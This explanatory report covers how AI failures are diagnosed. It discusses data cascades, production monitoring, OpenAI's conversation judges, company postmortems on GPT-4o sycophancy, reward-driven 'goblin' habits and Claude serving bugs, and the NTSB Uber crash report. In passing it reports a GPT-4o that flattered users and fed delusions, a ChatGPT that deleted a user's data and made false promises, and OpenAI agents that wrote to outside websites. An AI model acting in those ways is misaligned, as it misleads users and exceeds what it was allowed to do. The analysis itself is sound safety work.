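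Outsiders often cannot fill this gap. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a model made biased by the instructions for the people who rated its answers during training. Only the developer is likely to have those instructions. The paper also warns that two car collisions may both be labeled "distribution shift" even though different conditions on the road triggered them.

Public reports are better evidence of what happened between a person and a system than of faults in the system's code or training data. A reader can often recognise a breakdown in the interaction from a description of the events alone. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts about 700 incidents into 12 failure modes in the interaction between people and agents. Two coders independently labelled 139 of the incidents, and their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 across the failure modes.

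### Data cascades

Interviews can reveal faults that never appear in a repository or the news. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews that a team at Google conducted in 2020 with 53 people who applied AI in fields such as health, farming and wildlife conservation. Of these people, 23 were in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. The paper describes "data cascades", in which a problem with data causes a series of harmful effects later in a project. Of the 53 people, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a given project.

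The most common trigger was contact with a changing physical world, which 54.7% of the interviewees reported. For example, bad weather can move a traffic camera slightly and cause a model to miss violations. The next most common triggers were too little knowledge of the field of application (43.4%), conflicting incentives (32.1%) and poor documentation between organisations (20.8%).

In a wildlife project in India, a model predicted where poachers would strike, but the patrols disputed its predictions. The developers then learned that most of the poaching attacks were missing from their data. If the patrols had followed the model, they might have concentrated on some areas and left others open to poachers. The program raised no error because it had learned correctly from incomplete records.

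Cascades that began with the physical world took up to two or three years to appear, almost always after deployment. A researcher who classifies failures by the stage at which they appeared would put such a case under deployment, while one who classifies them by the stage at which they began would put it under data collection. Two studies of the same failures could therefore report very different shares for each stage.

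The 92% figure is the share of interviewees who reported a cascade, not the probability that a project will suffer one. The researchers found many of the interviewees through professional networks and personal contacts, and counted effects that ranged from wasted time to harm to the public. They chose not to measure agreement between coders because they regarded the codes as part of their process, not as a result. The study is good evidence that experienced practitioners commonly meet such problems, and its accounts of how the problems develop are more useful than the percentage.

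Later interviews suggest that bad data now comes from more sources. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) also examines synthetic data, one model's judgements of another model's work, and the information agents receive while carrying out a task.

### Tracing a failure back through a live system

The focus groups of Leest and colleagues give a closer view of diagnosis, because the teams described specific incidents step by step. After an alarm, engineers look for something that changed upstream shortly before the trouble began. They mainly check three kinds of record:

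- *Code.* Engineers read the scripts that filter and combine data, looking for a filter that removes too much or a wrong condition for joining two tables.
- *Configuration.* They look for changed settings, including the rules that turn a model's predictions into actions. A new rule can be technically valid and still make no sense.
- *Schemas.* A schema describes the columns of a table and the type of data in each. If the supplier of the data changes it, later steps may read the wrong values.

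A change that coincides with a failure is only a possible cause until engineers test it, like the new release in the pedestrian detector example.

Some teams had ways to narrow the search. One used a diagram of its data flow, which its pipeline software produced automatically, to trace a fall in the number of samples to a single filter. Another found that its predictions had shifted for every group of customers, with more false alarms in some groups and more missed cases in others. A change in customers' behaviour would probably have affected only some groups, so the team suspected an internal fault. The cause was an outage in a system that supplied its data.

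Provenance records show which data, code and settings produced a result. The teams often had such records already because their software stored old versions of code and configuration by default. But the records and the alarms were in separate tools, and one participant said that "no one goes ahead and automatically correlates it". An engineer could see that a configuration had changed and that the predictions had jumped, but had to match the two by hand.

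Commercial products are similarly divided. Some track a model's inputs and predictions, while others track tables and data-processing jobs. Responsibility is also divided, so engineers who receive an alarm may not know about a change another team made. None of the participants used causal graphs in production to find the causes of shifts in their data, although the method of Budhathoki and colleagues was already four years old. A team can hardly start drawing such a graph without a map of how data reach the model.

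Leest and colleagues did not compare participants' accounts with dashboards, alarm settings or incident records. Participants could also describe only the faults they had found. Somebody eventually noticed the filter that excluded a quarter of one team's data, but participants could not have mentioned a similar filter that was still running unnoticed.

### How strong the evidence from the literature is

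*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, published in November 2026, reviews 94 sources, 37 of them academic and 57 from outside academic journals and conferences, such as preprints and websites. Thirty-one of the sources report difficulty in isolating root causes, more than report any of the other 18 challenges. Unclear responsibilities and missing skills come second, with 30 sources. A difference of one source is too small to show which problem is worse, and the focus groups' experience suggests that the two are connected.

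About two-thirds of the mentions of challenges come from papers, websites and a blog that present a monitoring method or tool. Their writers have a reason to emphasise the problems their own product addresses. The other third come from studies of practitioners, although these make up less than a fifth of the sources.

The review also found gaps in monitoring, which suggest that diagnosis is hard independently of anyone's complaints. No source describes monitoring all five layers of a system, from data preparation to the application that uses the predictions, and only eight cover four layers. An engineer whose tools leave out a layer cannot trace a fault into that layer. There is also little evidence that the available tools help. Of 78 sources that present a method or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine report tests in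 live use.

### Diagnosis from users' reactions

In five of the seven focus groups, the teams relied on people to notice wrong results, sometimes through what participants called "an angry phone call". OpenAI has tried to automate this for ChatGPT. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how the company uses language models as judges of past conversations, provided the users' settings allow it. The procedure has three steps:

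1. A judge looks for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse. The user may complain openly or just become more discouraged.
2. The judge works out whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could explain the change, and quotes the evidence.
3. Models group the diagnoses to find recurring problems.

The judges do not receive a list of failures to look for, so they can find kinds that nobody has thought to test for. In one conversation, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data but did not make clear whether to delete whole rows. ChatGPT supplied code that deleted entire rows, without asking for confirmation or suggesting a backup. The mistake became clear only when the user reported that all the data was gone. In another conversation, ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background and gave delivery times, then said hours later that it could not do the work.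 The judge detected the false promise because ChatGPT's statements contradicted each other.

Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Checking these conversations first would therefore find violations faster, but checking only these could miss most of them. For example, if mood worsened in one conversation in ten, and those conversations were twice as likely as the others to contain a violation, they would make up only 2/11, or 18%, of the conversations with violations. In the other 82%, the user's mood would not have worsened.

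Some failures, such as flattery or a confident wrong answer that the user wanted to hear, may improve their mood. Conversely, a user may become angry because ChatGPT rightly refused a request. Mood can also reveal a failure by accident. One user wanted help with a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judge flagged the conversation because the draft messages expressed distress, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch".

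OpenAI also tested the judges on conversations in which human experts had rated the severity of any problems. GPT-5 did better than the older models o3 and o1, both at finding problems without raising false alarms and at estimating their severity. However, OpenAI deliberately included a higher proportion of problems than occurs in real use, and this proportion affects how often a judge's flags are correct. For example, if a judge flags 90% of bad conversations and 5% of good ones, about 95% of its flags are correct when half the conversations are bad, but only about 15% are correct when one in a hundred is bad.

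As a further check, the judges compared GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 using the text of users' conversations. They found that GPT-5 had more problems with tone than GPT-4o but made fewer untrue statements, and that GPT-5.1 followed instructions better than GPT-5. These findings matched what users and OpenAI had already said about the models, which shows that the method can recover known differences. The check does not measure how many unknown problems the method misses.

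Like DeFA, the judges locate a mistake but don't explain why it happened. ChatGPT may have failed to ask which data to delete because training rewarded quick answers, or because the training examples contained few ambiguous requests. Deciding between these explanations would take experiments like those on Claude's blackmail.

To estimate how many failures went unnoticed, people would need to examine cases that raised no alarm. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* recommends checking a sample of these cases alongside the flagged ones. For ChatGPT, experts could read 1,000 randomly chosen conversations in which the user's mood did not get worse. If they found violations in 10 of them, the estimated rate among all such conversations would be about 1%, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.5% to 1.8%.

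## Company reports on failures in training and deployment

Experts who read 1,000 conversations can estimate how often ChatGPT fails unnoticed, but they cannot find out why. The company that runs the model is better able to find the cause because it has the training data, the reward scores and the software that serves users, and it can change one of them and observe the effect. In published postmortems of failures that reached users, OpenAI traced two failures to training, and Anthropic traced two periods of poor performance to six faults in the software and settings around its models.

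### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it uncritically praised virtually any idea and supported delusions. OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

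OpenAI watched early use over the weekend and by Sunday clearly saw that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model is given before the user's message. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI took longer to diagnose the fault than to repair it. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison called the statement "relatively thin", but thought it notable that OpenAI had published one at all. Three days later, the company emphasised the combined effect of several changes. It builds each update from many small adjustments, which it tests separately and then combines. This update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, and added a reward signal based on users'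 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI now believed that these changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Changes that look harmless separately can together cause training to favour flattery. As a hypothetical example, suppose the main reward signal scores an honest answer 2.5 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the comparison 1 point towards flattery. With one change the honest answer still leads by 1.5 points, and with two it leads by 0.5. With all three the flattering answer leads by 0.5, and training starts to make it more likely. Testing each change separately would reveal no problem. Dropping any one of them would have prevented the failure, so all three pass the counterfactual test and no single change is the root cause.

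OpenAI published no evidence that separates the effects of the individual changes. Restoring the old version showed that the fault lay somewhere in the update. To find out where, the company would have had to train versions with different combinations of the three changes, of which there are eight. It reports no such runs, and is suitably cautious in calling its account an "early assessment" and saying that each change "may have played a part". The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are the most plausible contributor, because people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. The case for memory is weaker, because OpenAI had seen it make flattery worse in some conversations but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

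The public failure lasted only days, but OpenAI had missed signs of it before the release. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, though they did not identify flattery as the problem. None of the tests required for launch measured flattery, and the results of the behaviour tests OpenAI did run looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new version liked it, and OpenAI gave this more weight than the testers' doubts.

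The measures in that A/B test included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. The new reward signal had trained the model on the same kind of rating, so the test was poorly suited to catching a model that had become too eager to please. OpenAI has since committed to testing for flattery before a launch and to letting behaviour problems block a launch.

### Goblins and gremlins

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. The company began checking for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to count those too. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The model used the words in metaphors, and the company did not find the increase especially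 alarming.

With GPT-5.4, a few months later, the increase was larger, and OpenAI looked again. This time it split ChatGPT's responses by personality, a setting with which users choose a style of conversation. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Per response, it therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT did:

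(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

A general internet trend of mentioning goblins would have affected the personalities more evenly. But the difference between personalities did not show that training was the cause, because the Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk more about fantasy games.

OpenAI next examined the reward signals. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. Users' interests cannot explain this, because the task was the same in each comparison. However, an answer with a goblin in it may also be more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured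 those. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the same answer again could separate the effect of the word from that of the playfulness, but OpenAI does not report doing this.

The Nerdy reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but OpenAI found that mentions of goblins rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt. The company attributes this to a feedback loop. The reward favours playful answers, some of which contain goblins, so the model produces more goblins. Developers then use some of the model's answers as examples for further training, which makes goblins more common still. A search of the examples used for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also identified other overused creatures, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

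The parallel rise fits this account, but it would also fit any other change in training that made creature words more likely everywhere. OpenAI reports no training run without the Nerdy reward, which would have been a direct test like the retraining experiments on blackmail. Later events give the account some support. Mentions fell in one version of GPT-5.4 when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. GPT-5.5 never had that personality but still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, so the Nerdy prompt cannot be the whole explanation.

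OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Employees who tried GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them. The instruction doesn't fix the underlying behavior, and OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the goblins back.

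Months passed between the first count and the diagnosis. No test score had collapsed and no measurement from training had jumped, so nothing pointed to a particular change. The judges that Sheahan describes start from conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, and they might have missed the habit because a single goblin could even be charming.

### Three faults behind the same complaints

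In early August 2025, users began to report that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic could not distinguish these reports from the normal variation in feedback, and opened an investigation only late in the month. It found three unrelated faults, which Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes:

| Fault | Began | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs | Corrected routing from 4 September |
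| Server misconfiguration | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | Rollback on 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | The most probable next word sometimes disappeared from consideration | Rollbacks on 4 and 12 September |

The routing error initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, the system that spreads requests over the available servers. The change unintentionally sent more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of requests.

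About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Even a low rate per request can affect that many users. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 requests would have a 30% chance of at least one going to the wrong server. The actual chances were not independent, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. Some users therefore got one bad answer after another while others saw nothing wrong, and their reports contradicted each other.

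Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. When few requests were misrouted, the drop in the average score may also have been too small to notice. Suppose Claude answers 80% of test questions correctly on the right servers and only 40% on the wrong ones. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the average score falls by about 0.3 percentage points. In a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone often moves the score by more than a point. If 16% go to the wrong servers, the score falls by 6.4 points, which is easy to see, but only if the test questions are routed the same way as users' requests. Anthropic has since committed to running quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users.

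Privacy rules also slowed the search because they limit when engineers may read conversations, especially ones that users have not reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with a load-balancing change that looked ordinary.

Overlapping faults also weaken the counterfactual test. If three faults each cause a third of the complaints, repairing one leaves two-thirds of them, and engineers may conclude that they repaired the wrong thing. Sorting the complaints by symptom, model, platform and date before testing a repair helps. A Thai greeting in the middle of an English answer has far fewer possible causes than a complaint that "Claude seems worse". The misconfiguration that caused such stray characters was also the first of the three faults that Anthropic dealt with.

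### The workaround that hid a bug

The compiler bug had a longer history. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and choosing among the most likely ones. On Google's TPU chips, Anthropic's models split this calculation across several chips, which must produce the same ranking. In December 2024, engineers found that the calculation occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, a setting at which the model should always choose that token. They added a workaround for this case.

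They later traced the problem to rounding. The models calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to more precise 32-bit numbers. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.4005 both round to roughly 0.4004 in the 16-bit format, while in 32 bits the second is still larger. Steps that should have agreed on the most likely token could therefore disagree, and that token was sometimes dropped.

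In August 2025, the engineers rewrote the code to remove the mismatch. They also removed the workaround, because they believed they had fixed the root cause. The mismatch was a real cause, but the workaround had been hiding a second one in the approximate method the software used to find the most likely tokens quickly. This method was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely candidates, but it returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

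A workaround that removes a symptom also removes evidence that engineers need to check their diagnosis. While this one was in place, engineers could not tell from the absence of dropped tokens whether the rounding problem was the only fault. Removing the workaround therefore tested the diagnosis as well as tidying the code, and Anthropic ended up running that test on its users. It would have been safer to try the new code without the workaround on a separate system first, in many configurations, though even that might have missed this bug, because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

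The engineers eventually isolated the bug in a short program, which gave wrong results on the TPU and correct ones on an ordinary processor, and sent it to the compiler's developers. This is the strongest evidence for a cause in any of the published cases, because the program ran without users, traffic or a language model, so none of these could have caused the wrong results.

Running the program could not show which complaints the bug had caused. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Haiku 3.5, but judged only that complaints about Opus 3 were consistent with it. Engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but they rolled back the change there too as a precaution. They then switched to an exact method of finding the most likely tokens, having discovered during the investigation that it was no longer too slow to use.

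### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic published another account of three overlapping problems, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. This time the faults were in Claude Code and two related products:

- From 4 March to 7 April 2026, Claude Code used medium instead of high reasoning effort unless the user changed the setting. Claude usually answers better when it reasons for longer, but at high effort the program sometimes appeared to freeze.
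- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug deleted Claude's earlier reasoning from some conversations.
- From 16 to 20 April, the system prompt told Claude to write no more than 25 words between uses of its tools, and to keep most final answers to 100 words.

Anthropic had chosen the lower effort setting deliberately and announced it inside the program. In its tests, the setting gave slightly worse results with much less waiting. The company only had to accept that users disliked this tradeoff, which took about a month. It first tried to make the setting more visible, but most users left it at medium. Fortune (2026) linked the complaints to the lower setting nine days before the postmortem appeared.

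The deletion of Claude's reasoning was a true bug. Claude Code normally keeps this reasoning in the conversation so that Claude can see why it made earlier changes. Anthropic also caches recent conversations, so the next message takes less computation to process. After a long pause, the conversation drops out of the cache and the system has to process all of it again. Engineers therefore wanted to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, the program cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block.

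This mechanism accounts well for the forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices that users described. Anthropic believes it also explains separate complaints that people were reaching their usage limits too quickly. Because of the constant deletions, later requests no longer matched the cache, so each used more of the allowance.

The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One was an internal-only experiment with message queuing. The other changed how the program displayed Claude's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tried the version customers had. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

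Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. The result is encouraging, but the engineers already knew which changes to submit, and they do not report how often the reviewer raises false alarms on ordinary changes.

To study the length limits, the engineers used ablation, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. They also ran a broader set of tests than before the release, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. With enough tests, one such drop could easily be chance, though its appearance in both models makes that less likely. Anthropic gives neither the number of tests nor a margin of error. Removing single lines can also miss effects that several lines produce together, and Anthropic writes that the limits caused damage in combination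 with other changes to the prompt.

### Whether three changes explain the complaints

Each of the three changes probably made Claude Code worse, but it is less certain that they account for most of what users noticed. On 2 April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions with 17,871 reasoning blocks and 234,760 tool uses. According to VentureBeat, she traced the start of a sharp fall in reasoning depth to February, before the earliest change in Anthropic's postmortem, which dates from March.

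Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team (bcherny on the forum Hacker News) had offered two explanations for the earlier fall, neither of which appears in the postmortem. The first was that Claude Code had stopped displaying Claude's reasoning. Saved sessions therefore no longer contained it, and anyone analyzing them could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning, so part of the fall would be an illusion. The second was that Opus 4.6 had been setting the length of its own reasoning since 9 February, which would make part of the fall real.

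InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) concludes that the symptoms in Laurenzo's analysis closely match Anthropic's three causes. The symptoms, which included a shift from studying code first to editing it straight away, do match well, but the starting date does not.

Between 11 and 15 April, none of the three changes was in force, at least for people who had installed the latest version. If the changes caused most of the trouble, complaints should have dropped then and risen again on the 16th. Anthropic could count complaints by date and version, but it has not published a count.

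The postmortem also does not break down the harm by change. The only effect size it gives is the 3% drop from the length limits, which were in force for just four days, long after the complaints began. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, cites a far larger figure from Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec and whose team measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. The two figures come from different tests and cover different changes, so they need not conflict, but the 3% figure is weak evidence of how bad the whole period was.

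### From correlation to cause

All the investigations began with a correlation, usually between complaints and a date, a product or a setting. They went different distances beyond it:

| Failure | Best evidence for the cause | What remains open | How firmly the company puts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Rollback of the whole update | Which changes mattered | "Early assessment", "we believe" |
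| Creature words | Rewards compared on the same tasks | Whether they would have spread without the Nerdy reward | "The evidence suggests" |
| Claude's routing error | Requests traced to the wrong servers | How much worse the answers were | As fact |
| Compiler bug | A short program that reproduces it | Its effect on Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Confirmed for Haiku 3.5 only |
| Deleted reasoning | A fault in the code that fits the symptoms | How many sessions it affected | As fact, but "we believe" for usage limits |
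| Length limits | Ablation of the system prompt | Results of the other tests | As fact |

A rollback is the quickest repair, but it is often the weakest evidence of what caused a failure because it reverses every change in an update at once. OpenAI's rollback would have worked equally well if the fresher data had caused all the flattery and the thumbs ratings had been harmless. Splitting traffic into groups narrows the search for a cause, but it doesn't change anything in the system, so it cannot rule out that the users in one group differ from the rest.

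Reproducing a fault and ablating a prompt both involve changing one thing and keeping everything else the same. This is much easier with software than with training. An engineer can test a prompt with and without one line in an afternoon, but removing one reward signal means retraining part of a model. This difference helps explain why Anthropic could state most of its conclusions as fact, while OpenAI could do so for few of its own.

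OpenAI is less careful at the start of its report on goblins, where it writes that it unknowingly gave high rewards to creature metaphors and that "from there, the goblins spread". It adds the qualification "the evidence suggests" only after describing the experiments. Second-hand accounts tend to omit such qualifications. InfoQ, for example, reports a "3% quality drop" from the length limits without mentioning that it appeared in one of several tests.

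### Postmortems as evidence

Outsiders could not have written these accounts. Laurenzo had thousands of session files and could show that Claude's behaviour had changed, but could not see the code that deleted the reasoning. Developers outside OpenAI could count mentions of goblins but could not inspect the reward that favoured them. Even so, Anthropic credits users who sent specific, reproducible examples with making the repairs to Claude Code possible, and Willison (2026) took the postmortem as confirmation that users' complaints had been "grounded in real problems".

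The companies also admit things that make them look bad. OpenAI released a model after its own testers had expressed doubts, and Anthropic's engineers removed a workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. A company has little reason to invent such details, so they deserve more trust than its denials. In both postmortems Anthropic denies that it deliberately makes its models worse, and in the first it rules out doing so because of demand or server load. Many users suspected in 2026 that it was doing so for those reasons. The company told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but that the problems in Claude Code had specific technical causes. Neither postmortem contains the data on load and quality that readers would need to check the denials.

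Motives are especially hard to verify. Anthropic says it cleared old reasoning after a pause so that resuming would be faster and cost the user less. A commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that the company mainly wanted to cut its own costs. All three motives could be true at once, and none of them affects the diagnosis of the bug.

An explanation that a company gives during a failure can also be badly incomplete, even if it is sincere and detailed. In Nolan's account, Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and later described some of the changes as responses to users' wishes. In his reply to Laurenzo in early April, Cherny defended the lower effort setting as a good compromise for most users. He did not mention the bug that was deleting Claude's reasoning at the time, presumably because the engineers had not yet found it.

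The finished postmortem may also have gaps. According to InfoQ, users complained that Claude Code was handing tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected. The postmortem does not discuss this. One user also reported that the length limits were still in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. That user had written a small program to counteract the limits and four other suspected problems, and got better results. Because the program addressed all five problems at once, the improvement cannot show which of them mattered, although InfoQ treats it as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis.

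A corrective action also needs a check that it worked, but companies rarely publish one. In September 2025, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests after finding it hard to tell reports of a real decline from ordinary feedback. In April 2026, it described the same difficulty in almost the same words, and its tests had again failed to reproduce the problem at first. This does not prove that the earlier measures failed, because they concerned the servers that run the models, which the 2026 faults did not affect. But Anthropic had not applied the lesson to Claude Code, where staff often used a different version from the one customers used.

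The most serious weakness of company reports is that companies select what they publish. Each of these investigations ended with a cause the company could name and a repair it could announce. A company has much less to publish when it finds no cause, so outsiders cannot tell how often such investigations succeed. Anthropic notes that it does not normally share this much technical detail. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had written to outside websites, and that OpenAI acknowledged the incident only after independent researchers had published an account of it.

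Eleven days later OpenAI released new rules for such disclosures, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. Pearl (2026) notes in *Be Transparent Only If Asked* that OpenAI intends to publish such reports sooner, whether or not it has "fully explained or mitigated" the behaviour. This should bring out some of the failures whose causes remain unknown, but it should also lead to more provisional explanations, like the first one for GPT-4o's flattery. OpenAI still decides what to report. An analyst quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) called the framework a step in the right direction, but pointed out that the process "remains internal and voluntary".

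How convincing a postmortem is therefore depends on how far the reader trusts the company's choice of evidence. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judges another OpenAI report in this way. That report covers a mistake that let the models' written reasoning influence their rewards. The reviewer found it very reasonable if the missing details favoured OpenAI, but "absolutely not convincing" if the company had picked its evidence to reassure readers.

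## Accident investigations by outside bodies

An accident board with legal powers can look for evidence that a company leaves out of its postmortem. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents, states their probable causes and recommends changes. It can compel people and companies to supply evidence, but it cannot fine them or order them to follow its recommendations. It does not assign blame, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages, so a company risks less by answering frankly to the board than in court.

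### Six seconds in Tempe

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the death of a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk, when a modified Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group used as a test car hit her at 39 mph. Experimental software was driving the car, and one employee, the operator, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

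The car sensed its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its class and its earlier positions. The car's records show what the software made of the woman:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
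| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

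Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. If the classification then stayed the same for a moment, the software could predict the object's movement, but it predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along a lane, not across it. The earlier positions would have shown something moving sideways towards the car's lane, whatever its class. The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have treated crossing the road away from a crosswalk as a likely goal.

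The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then held back the brakes for one second. Uber had built in this delay, called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the delay, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gently. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

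Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved the woman. The software had already calculated that it could not avoid her within its braking limits, so it would only have started the gentle slowdown a second earlier. Uber had also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, a car that braked immediately within those limits would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph.

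The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between two commands. Volvo simulated the crash with its system switched on and varied how the woman walked. The car missed her in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo's system began braking 1.4 seconds before impact in the simulation, only 0.2 seconds before the point at which Uber's software recognised the emergency in the real crash, so late recognition alone does not explain the death. Volvo tested its own product and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got similar results on a track with a moving dummy.

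### The operator and the people above her

A camera inside the car recorded the operator looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She did so 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash, looked up about 1 second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

The car's operator told investigators that her phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet, on which operators noted unusual events. The tablet's data contradicted her claim about using it, and records that the police obtained from streaming companies showed that a television programme had been playing on her account throughout the trip. Uber could have used its own data to disprove her claim about the tablet, but it would have had trouble finding out what was on her phone.

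Outside investigators also checked whether the operator could have seen the woman. Four days after the crash, under the same lighting, police placed an officer in dark clothes with a bicycle at the roadside, and a colleague in the car could see the officer from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react. This estimate is cautious because it allows 2.1 seconds for stopping, while a car that brakes steadily covers only half the distance it would have covered at full speed in that time. In principle, full braking would have been just enough if it had begun about 1.1 seconds before the car, at full speed, would have reached the point of impact.

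Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. It gave both jobs to one person after the tablet made note-taking easier, and the change also let it run more cars. The interior cameras could have shown supervisors whether operators were watching the road, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the company's phone rule in the recordings they did review. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator in the crash.

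Uber's test division had no safety department and no safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager but had no experience in safety management. The division did train operators to expect pedestrians to cross outside crosswalks, but its software was not designed to handle that risk well.

Arizona required no application or safety plan from companies that tested with a person in the car. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) invited developers to submit safety assessments but did not require or evaluate them. Sixteen developers had submitted one by the time of the report, while 62 held permits to test in California.

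### The probable cause

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the vehicle operator's failure to monitor the driving environment and the automated system "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone".

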